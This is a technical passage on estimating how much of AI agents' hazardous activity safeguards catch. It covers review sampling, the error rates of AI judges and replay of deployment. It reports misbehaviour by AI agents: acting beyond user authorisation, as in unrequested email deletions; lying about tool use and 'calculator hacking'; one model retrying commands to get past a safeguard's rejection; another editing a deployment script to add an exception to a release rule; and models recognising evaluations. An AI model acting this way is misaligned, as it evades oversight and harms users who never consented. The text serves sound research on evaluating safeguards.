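Two-phase sampling reduces the number of tasks reviewers have to read. A fast automated screen, such as an AI model or a set of search rules, first flags suspicious tasks in a large random sample. Reviewers then read the flagged tasks and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

The unflagged sample is necessary because every screen misses something. A screen that catches 90 percent of hazardous actions still leaves 67 of the 666 among the unflagged tasks. The safeguard may have missed the same actions, since a subtle action can get past both. If all 67 got past the safeguard and the developer ignored them, estimated coverage would be 74.7 percent instead of 70.0, and the harm rate would be 252 instead of 318. The safeguard's own alerts are a very poor screen because they would lead reviewers to the actions it stopped and away from those it missed.

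Suppose the screen goes through 30,000 tasks, catches 180 of the 200 hazardous actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other tasks. Reviewers read all 776 flagged tasks and a random 1,500 of the 29,224 unflagged ones. This is less than a tenth of the original reading, but reviewers will probably find only about one of the 20 missed actions, and each one they find counts as 19.5 actions. The coverage estimate would be about 66 percent if the safeguard had let that one action through and about 72 percent if it had stopped it.

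| Unflagged tasks reviewed | Total tasks reviewed | Standard error of overall coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2,276 | 3.7 points |
| 6,000 | 6,776 | 2.6 points |
| All 29,224 | 30,000 | 2.2 points |

The table assumes that the safeguard stops actions at the same rate whether or not the screen catches them. Reviewing 6,000 unflagged tasks is a reasonable compromise. If the screen gives each task a score, the developer can do better by sampling more heavily from tasks that were nearly flagged, but even the lowest-scoring tasks must have some chance of being selected.

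### What reviewers have to decide

The log usually shows whether the safeguard blocked a particular tool call, but not whether the call was hazardous or whether the agent later did the same thing another way. A rubric (a fixed set of grading questions) can separate these judgements:

1. What did the user's instructions and settings allow?
2. Did the agent attempt something they did not allow?
3. Was that action irreversible or otherwise harmful?
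4. Did any attempt at it take effect?

An action is hazardous if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes. The safeguard stopped it if the answer to the fourth is no. Reviewers should answer the first three questions without seeing whether the safeguard intervened. Otherwise, a block may make a harmless action look hazardous, which would raise measured coverage.

The second and third questions need separate answers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The agent deletes several promotional emails itself, and the user loses nothing important but never authorised the deletions. In the paper's benchmark of 286 tasks, agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2 percent of runs, about as often when the action caused direct harm as when it didn't. A reviewer who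 looks only for damage will miss many of these cases, but a count of all unauthorised actions will include some that are reversible and harmless.

For each test task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions would exceed it. Reviewers of real sessions can similarly read the user's instructions and list the actions those instructions allow before looking at what the agent did. This should make them less likely to judge the agent by the outcome.

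### Disagreement about what the user authorised

How often reviewers disagree depends on the question they have to answer:

| Source | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) | Does this action fit the user's task, and if not, how does it depart from it? | Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 among three annotators |
| *AURA-Eval* (2026) | Is this action safe? | All three annotators agreed on 70 of 84 |
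| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) | Did the agent respect the stated limits throughout the run? | Both annotators agreed on 128 of 160 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the first figure is not directly comparable with the other two. The third question is the closest to what safeguard reviewers have to decide, and its two annotators disagreed on one run in five. Judging a whole run instead of a single action probably made it harder for them to agree.

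Lenient judgements can raise measured coverage by several points. Suppose reviewers find 200 hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks, and the safeguard stopped 122 of them. A more lenient reviewer decides that the user had authorised 20 of the 200, including 15 that the safeguard had not stopped, so those 20 no longer count as hazardous. Coverage on ungradeable tasks rises from 61 to 65 percent, and overall coverage rises from 70 to about 73 percent.

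A majority vote would hide disagreement between reviewers. It is better to have at least two people review each action independently and to report coverage with and without the disputed cases. Dropping unclear cases, as *AURA-Eval* did with scenarios that had no clear user request, is reasonable when building a benchmark, but in an estimate of real coverage it would remove the vague instructions, where a safeguard that has to infer consent is most likely to fail.

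Users often know best what they meant, so a developer could ask a random sample of them, soon after the task, whether they had wanted a particular action. Because some won't answer and others may approve of an action only because it turned out well, their answers work better as a check on the reviewers than as a replacement for them.

### How well AI judges grade agents

An AI judge can grade thousands of actions for the price of a few hours of expert work, but its accuracy depends on what it checks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on simple checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They did poorly at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking the agent's actions across long logs.

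*Claw-Eval* (2026) found that a single AI judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44 percent) that fixed rules had caught, even though it had the full transcript and the grading program's source code. With so few violations, the judge's true miss rate could be from about 28 to 63 percent. Giving it the complete audit logs did not help. If the screen in the example missed 44 percent of hazardous actions, it would leave about 296 of the 666 unflagged. Fixed rules should therefore check anything they can express, such as whether a payment went to a new account, even in tasks that no program can grade as a whole.

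Agreement figures for AI judges can hide differences in what the judge and the reviewer count as safe. In one set of runs in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge and a human agreed on 99.3 percent of individual criteria, but they agreed on all criteria in only 91.7 percent of the runs. Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, the judge graded an agent as having handled sensitive data safely because the agent had never opened it. A rubric should settle such cases before grading starts.

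When annotators disagree with each other, a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the judge matched individual annotators 78.1 percent of the time, almost as often as the annotators matched each other. When both annotators agreed on a run, the judge matched them 85.2 percent of the time.

Conventional grading programs also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues found that 15.3 percent of the failure verdicts they audited in computer-use benchmarks were wrong. In 10.7 percent, the program rejected a valid solution, and in 4.7 percent, the task itself was broken. The error rate ranged from none of 24 runs in WorkArena to 5 of 23 in WebArena. They audited only recorded failures, so the study can't show how often programs pass a run that should fail. That error is more worrying for safeguards because it could hide a hazardous action that got through.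 A developer who audits graders should sample both passes and failures.

### Correct the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can correct its labels in the same way as a classifier's labels in usage data. Suppose an AI judge grades 1,000 hazardous actions from customer messages and concludes that 45 percent got past the safeguard. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it recognises 90 percent of the actions that got through. Its specificity is 0.85, meaning that it correctly labels 85 percent of those the safeguard stopped. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, and epidemiologists developed it for imperfect medical tests. Written with specificity instead of the false-positive rate, it gives

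true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.45 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40

So 40 percent got through, and coverage is 60 percent instead of the 55 percent the judge's labels imply.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to grade a sample too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for an interval that includes uncertainty from both samples. Suppose people and the judge both grade another 200 actions, of which 80 got through. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human labels alone, so using the judge's 1,000 labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels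 alone, although one was on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the human labels and adjusts for any difference between the judge's labels in the two samples:

estimate = human rate in small sample + k × (judged rate in large sample − judged rate in small sample)

In the plain version, k is 1. If people find that 42 percent of the 200 actions got through and the judge's rate for the same actions is 47 percent, the small sample probably contains slightly more missed actions than usual, because the judge's rate for the large sample is 45 percent. The estimate is therefore 42 + (45 − 47), or 40 percent. The judge's bias affects both of its rates and cancels out, provided that both samples come from the same population. A refined version, PPI++, chooses k to minimise the error and gives less weight to a poor judge's labels.

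| Method | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|
| Judge's 1,000 labels, uncorrected | 1.6 points, but biased by 5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, k = 1 | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best k (0.61) | 2.6 points |

In the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), PPI++ intervals were 3 to 15 times shorter than Rogan–Gladen intervals. The difference was largest when the judge's accuracy was close to chance.

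Adding more AI labels helps only up to a point. Kim shows that a study with AI labels still needs at least a fraction 1 − R² of the human labels it would need without them, where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. In the example, R² is about 0.55, so people would still have to grade at least 45 percent as many actions. With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings would be as informative as 200 human ratings without AI.

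The gain also depends on how the developer drew the sample. After Liu and colleagues divided cases into ten groups by AI score, even the best fixed linear correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores. A developer with few labels can therefore get most of the benefit from stratifying by the judge's score and skip the correction.

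### When a correction carries over to other tasks

One could measure the judge's error rates on gradeable tasks, where a program supplies the right answers, and use those rates to correct its labels on ungradeable tasks. Whether this correction works depends on how the two groups of tasks differ.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the human-labelled sample differs from the tasks being estimated only in the share of actions that got through. Lee and colleagues showed this in simulations that fixed the judge's error rates and varied the true rate in the human-labelled sample from 25 to 75 percent, while prediction-powered inference became biased. In the example, suppose a developer used human labels from office work, where 25 percent of hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks get through, to correct the judge's 45 percent for customer messages. Plain prediction-powered inference would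 give 36 percent, while Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 40 percent.

Rogan–Gladen also fails if the judge's error rates differ. Suppose vague requests lower the judge's specificity from 0.85 to 0.75. The judge would then report that 51 percent of the actions in customer messages got through, and a correction based on the old specificity would give 48 percent instead of the true 40 percent. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it magnifies such errors more when the judge is less accurate.

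A judge's error rates can vary a lot depending on which model it grades, even within one subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a comparison that favored the wrong model with high confidence. A developer who compares two agents or two versions of a safeguard should check the judge's error rates separately for each.

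Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a related problem with judges that give a probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted the probabilities using labels from one domain, such as mathematics, and applied the adjustment in another, such as summarising. Platt scaling, a common adjustment method, made the probabilities less accurate in 34 percent of 448 transfers. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain reduced this to 12 percent. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, made the probabilities less accurate in 13 percent of cases with labels from the old domain and 9 percent with 16 labels from the new one. Part of the drop from 34 to 9 percent therefore came from the choice of method.

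Density-ratio weights did not help because a classifier could typically tell texts from different domains apart perfectly, which left no overlap for the weights to use. The main judges were small models, and each domain had only 40 questions, so the percentages may not carry over to current judges. But gradeable and ungradeable tasks can differ in the same way as these domains. The safest approach is to draw the human labels at random from the ungradeable tasks the developer wants to measure, even if that means fewer labels.

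### Sessions that reviewers may not read

Real sessions contain private messages, customer records and business secrets. If users or contracts don't allow anyone to read a session, its chance of selection is zero, and no weighting can correct for that. Sessions from users who agree to review may not represent the rest, because people who handle sensitive material are less likely to agree, and their agents may have more opportunities to do harm.

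The developer can treat unreadable sessions as a separate stratum and bound their effect on coverage. Suppose a quarter of the hazardous actions in ungradeable tasks occur in such sessions. With no assumption about how many of those actions were covered, overall coverage in the example would be between 60.4 and 76.1 percent, even if the reviewers measured everything else exactly. That range is much narrower than the original 31.8 to 94.6 percent, but it still includes the company's 75 percent requirement.

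There are several ways to shrink the unreadable share:

- A customer's own staff can review the sessions using the developer's rubric and send back only counts.
- An AI judge can run inside the customer's systems. Someone with access still has to check a random sample of its labels, because error rates from other customers may not apply.
- Software can remove names and account numbers before review. This protects users but may also remove the evidence reviewers need, such as whether an email went to the right client.

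Missing evidence can make grading errors much harder to detect. When Dong and colleagues withheld screenshots from their two AI judges, one judge recognised 8 valid solutions that had been wrongly failed, down from 14, and the other recognised 6, down from 10. A developer who plans to redact sessions should first test the effect on some sessions that reviewers are allowed to read in full.

### When reviewers find no failures

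A small sample may contain no failures even if the safeguard sometimes fails. In the example, the safeguard misses 10 percent of hazardous actions in ungradeable software tasks. If the sample contains 12 such actions, there is a 28 percent chance that the safeguard catches them all. Measured coverage would then be 100 percent, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero.

The rule of three gives a better answer. If reviewers see no failures in n independent cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that limit, n successes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time. For 12 cases, the rule gives 25 percent, while the exact limit is 22 percent, because the rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. A 22 percent miss rate in software would let through about 9 hazardous actions per 100,000 tasks. That would lower overall coverage by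 less than one percentage point, so the company doesn't need more software cases to estimate the total.

Detecting rare but severe failures requires far larger samples. If reviewers read 30,000 random tasks and find no payment to a wrong account, the rate could still be as high as 10 per 100,000 tasks. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks with no such payment.

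The rule also assumes that reviewers would have noticed every failure. If an AI judge with the miss rate from *Claw-Eval* had read the 30,000 tasks instead, the upper limit would be about 18 per 100,000. If the judge's sensitivity is unknown, finding no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. An AI judge had often identified such problems in its written comments, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

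The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true failure rate when a judge reports no failures. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the formula gives −20 percent, which shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. With a specificity of 1, it gives zero whatever the sensitivity. Before relying on such a judge, a developer should plant known failures in the logs it reads and count how many it finds. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so people should also review a random sample of the tasks the judge cleared.

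## Replay real use as a check on the estimate

Reviewing logged tasks shows how well a safeguard has worked with the agent people already use. A new version of the agent has no logs before its release, but a developer can rerun old tasks with it. OpenAI has used this method, called deployment simulation, to forecast how often its chat models would misbehave, and then checked the forecasts against what happened after release. The method doesn't measure how often a safeguard stops misbehavior, but it is useful here because it starts from real use and needs no suite of gradeable tasks.

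### How deployment simulation works

The idea is to replay old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains. The full method has five steps, set out by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
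2. Remove the old model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have an AI grader check every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The grader checks the reply for a particular fault and doesn't have to determine whether the task succeeded. The sample can therefore include a request for help with a refund letter, even though no program can grade the letter's quality. Because the sample is random, its mix of tasks matches recent use and needs no reweighting.

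Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real traffic from evaluations, it labelled about 5 percent each of real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent of runs from conventional test suites. This difference could affect safeguard estimates too, because an agent that recognises a test may attempt fewer hazardous actions than it would in real use.

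### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered the first forecasts before release, then improved their software and registered new ones six weeks later, before looking at the real rates. The main results use the later forecasts, which were therefore not made entirely before release.

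Four of the 20 categories show how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, correctly predicting that the rate would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. OpenAI puts the median error across all the forecasts for the series at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast of 10 might mean a real rate of 15 or 6.7.

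The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Over three releases, 13 rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7. Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the scores could not show any change. The same problem arises when a safeguard stops everything in its test suite.

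For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about the same as guessing. This helps explain why the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use the good results for large changes to decide when to trust a forecast.

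Correcting one number also reversed the comparison with unchanged rates. In the registered analysis, someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With that error, the simulation was slightly ahead on average, and after the correction it was slightly behind. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Turn test scores into predicted rates

Williams and colleagues also used the difficult prompts to forecast actual rates. This required a conversion, because a model may fail 10 percent of prompts chosen for their difficulty but only a tiny share of ordinary ones. For each category, they fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

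log(real rate) = a × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + b

They estimated a and b from the three earlier models, then used GPT-5.4's test score to predict its real rate. If a is 1, halving the failure rate on the prompts halves the real rate. If a is 0.5, that halving lowers the real rate by only about 30 percent.

A developer that has audited earlier versions of a safeguard in real use could apply the same method instead of reweighting. Suppose two earlier versions of the example's safeguard missed 34 and 17 percent of hazardous actions in the suite, and audits found that they missed 60 and 42 percent in real use. Halving the suite's miss rate therefore multiplied the real miss rate by 0.7. The current version has halved the suite's miss rate again, to 8.5 percent, so the predicted real miss rate is 0.7 times 42, or about 29 percent. This gives 71 percent coverage, close to the true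 70.0 percent.

This conversion needs no data on task shares and corrects for both the mix of work and the ungradeable tasks. But it assumes that both will distort the new version's score as they did before. A line always fits two past versions perfectly, so the developer would have no sign that the assumption had failed.

OpenAI had only three earlier models, and the results were mixed. For sexual content, models that failed fewer difficult prompts had misbehaved more often in real use, so the fitted line sloped downward. GPT-5.4 failed slightly more prompts than any earlier model, so the line predicted a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but the real rate rose to 110.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed no prompts, and the forecast was 0.7 when the real rate was 11.4.

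The simulation's forecasts were better than the fitted line's in 6 of 9 categories. The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the fit after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

### The environment can matter more than the mix

A replay can go wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real system. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after GPT-5.4's release. They replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real rates. The model and conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the replay itself. They measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies to its own users with its replayed replies to GPT-5.2's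 users.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate replies and the software in the live product. They have since fixed this difference.

The mix of tasks can still matter for test suites. OpenAI compared two successive versions of one product, whose users probably asked for similar things, but a test suite can differ much more from real use. In the example, the mix accounts for 10.0 points of inflation. However, the finding shows that a developer who corrects the mix may still have a larger error left.

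Reweighting does not correct for an unrealistic environment. If a sandbox makes hazardous actions easier to recognise and raises coverage by 10 points in every stratum, the reweighted estimate will be 10 points too high whatever the weights. A mailbox test might do this if every outsider's address ended in "example.com".

A developer can look for such errors with OpenAI's method. The developer takes an agent and safeguard already in use, reproduces a sample of their real tasks in the sandbox, and compares the safeguard's coverage there with its coverage in the logs. Because the tasks are the same, a difference larger than chance would explain would suggest that the sandbox caused it.

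### Replay an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions depend on files, services and websites that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also risk causing the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the agent's tools. They replayed about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees, replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5.

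The model that imitated the tools had four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command could get the identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

Another AI model tested the realism by trying to pick out the real ending of a run shown next to a simulated one. When the simulation used none of the aids, the model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulation used all four, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

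A replay that convinces the judge could still contain too many or too few hazardous actions, since the judge may overlook details that lead an agent to take them. A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. Misbehaviour rates were similar to those in the real runs, although OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the error bars.

OpenAI has since used the method for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra had 34 flagged actions and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. The judge picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, so the replay was realistic but still distinguishable from real use.

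In the same replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which casts some doubt on the replay's realism. The original runs came from a mix of other models, so part of the difference may be due to GPT-6 Astra itself. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

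### Tasks that nobody can replay

Replay avoids selecting for gradeable tasks, but it selects in other ways. For the chat study, Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments because their software could not process them. They also left out business accounts, the API and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. People attach contracts, ledgers and customer lists, so the missing conversations may well include work where mistakes have serious consequences.

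The coding replays had stricter conditions. The 120,000 runs came from traffic for which OpenAI had a full record of the code. The GPT-6 Astra replay also required a recoverable workspace and at least one tool call. A run that changed a live database or depended on a supplier's website is harder to reconstruct than one that edited a few files, so the need to reconstruct runs probably selects against irreversible actions, as the reset condition does for gradeable tasks.

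The refund negotiation is a borderline case. A replay can show what the new agent would write next, given the merchant's last email, but continuing past that point would require a made-up answer from the merchant. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more, but those experiments did not test negotiation by agents.

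In the example, suppose a developer can replay all gradeable tasks but only half of the ungradeable ones in each stratum. The replay then represents 727 of the 1,060 hazardous actions per 100,000 tasks. If everything else is accurate, the replay puts coverage at 74.2 percent, 4.2 points too high, because ungradeable tasks are still underrepresented.

Counting the replayed ungradeable tasks twice would correct the figure to 70.0 percent, but only if the safeguard does equally well on the ungradeable tasks that nobody can replay. Without that assumption, real coverage could be from 50.9 to 82.3 percent, a range half as wide as the original 31.8 to 94.6 percent. The developer should therefore report the share of tasks it could not replay, by kind of work.

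### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers without access to private logs can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9 percent of cases, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less, somewhat better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

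That accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years old, but it may not extend to agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. They found much larger errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work.

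They put forecast errors for the six agent-related categories at about 37 times those in the other categories. That ratio is doubtful, because they also report an average error factor of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. A few extreme ratios may account for the larger number. But forecasts for the agent-related categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events.

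Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. For safeguards, the lack of public agent logs is a bigger obstacle. A replay of WildChat cannot show whether a safeguard would stop an agent from deleting a folder, because the people in those chats had no agent with access to their folders.

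### Adapt the replay to safeguard coverage

OpenAI's forecasts are rates of misbehaviour per reply or task, which correspond most closely to the example's hazard rate (λ). To estimate coverage, the developer also needs to know how many of the hazardous actions the safeguard stopped. The easiest way to find out is to run the new safeguard on the actions already in the logs. This needs no simulated tools and compares two safeguards fairly on the same actions.

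But the logs don't record what the agent would have done if it had been blocked. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a Codex safeguard in which a second model can reject commands. In test runs that began just after a rejection, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it 5 percent of the time, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. If a safeguard blocked 90 percent of first attempts and the agent bypassed 5 percent of those blocks, real coverage would be 85.5 percent.

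A fuller replay would run the agent and the safeguard together from the user's request to the end of the task, including any retries after a block. The simulated environment should include the safeguard's own settings, because an agent may change them. In one of the flagged runs, GPT-6 Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception to a rule that allowed releases only from the main branch of the code.

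Replay works for permission rules and classifiers, but not for human approval, because the user who would have clicked "allow" is absent. An AI model could play the user, but it might read permission prompts more carefully than real users do.

The replay also has to include enough hazardous actions to estimate coverage precisely. In the example, 20,000 replayed tasks would contain about 212 hazardous actions, for a standard error of about 3 points. Severe hazards are much rarer. GPT-6 Astra's 54,218 tasks produced only 34 serious flags, and if a safeguard had stopped 70 percent of 34 such actions, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. For very rare harms, replay cannot replace deliberate attacks on the safeguard. OpenAI says its chat replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

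However, replay can reveal hazards that nobody thought to put in the suite. Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is a single case examined in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Test a reweighted estimate after release

A developer can check a reweighted estimate the way OpenAI checked its forecasts. Before release, the developer writes down the estimate, the rules for counting hazardous actions, the target population and the period for the check, which for GPT-5.4 ran from 7 to 21 days after release. The developer then reviews a random sample of real tasks from the chosen period, including ungradeable ones, and calculates coverage by the same rules.

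If the result differs from the estimate, further comparisons can show why. Suppose the developer of the example's safeguard predicts 81.5 percent coverage, and finance then grows from 10 to 20 percent of tasks while the other kinds of work shrink in proportion. Leaving sampling error aside, the check would give these results:

| Coverage figure | Result | Change from the row above | Source of the change |
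|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted estimate before release | 81.5% | | |
| Same suite results, weighted by hazardous actions after release | 78.5% | −3.0 points | Mix of work |
| Real coverage on gradeable tasks, with the same weights | 78.5% | 0 points | Test environment |
| Real coverage on all tasks | 66.3% | −12.2 points | Ungradeable tasks |

The third row shows no change because the example's suite represents gradeable tasks correctly. If coverage did drop in that row, the developer should first look for differences between the sandbox and the live system. Better usage data alone would not have prevented the drop in the last row.

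The overall figure should not be the only test, because errors can cancel out. A suite too easy in finance and too hard in software could still produce the right total. OpenAI's 20 categories gave it 20 comparisons from one release, while the example's four kinds of work would give only four. A developer may therefore need several releases to tell whether its estimates are reliable or were right once by chance.

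The estimate should also be compared with a simple baseline, as OpenAI's forecasts were. For a safeguard, the baseline would be the coverage measured in the last audit of real use. If coverage was 72 percent in an audit of the previous version and is actually 70 percent in the new one, a reweighted estimate of 81.5 percent is less accurate than assuming no change.

Using the same AI grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable. However, the replay and the check may then agree only because they share the grader's errors, so human reviewers should grade a random sample from each.

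A developer also never learns how accurate its forecast was for a version it doesn't release. If it holds back the versions with the worst forecasts, its record will contain only versions that looked safe. Changing the safeguard between forecast and release causes a similar problem, because the forecast then describes a version that nobody used. The developer can avoid this by replaying the final version before release and keeping the earlier forecast on record.
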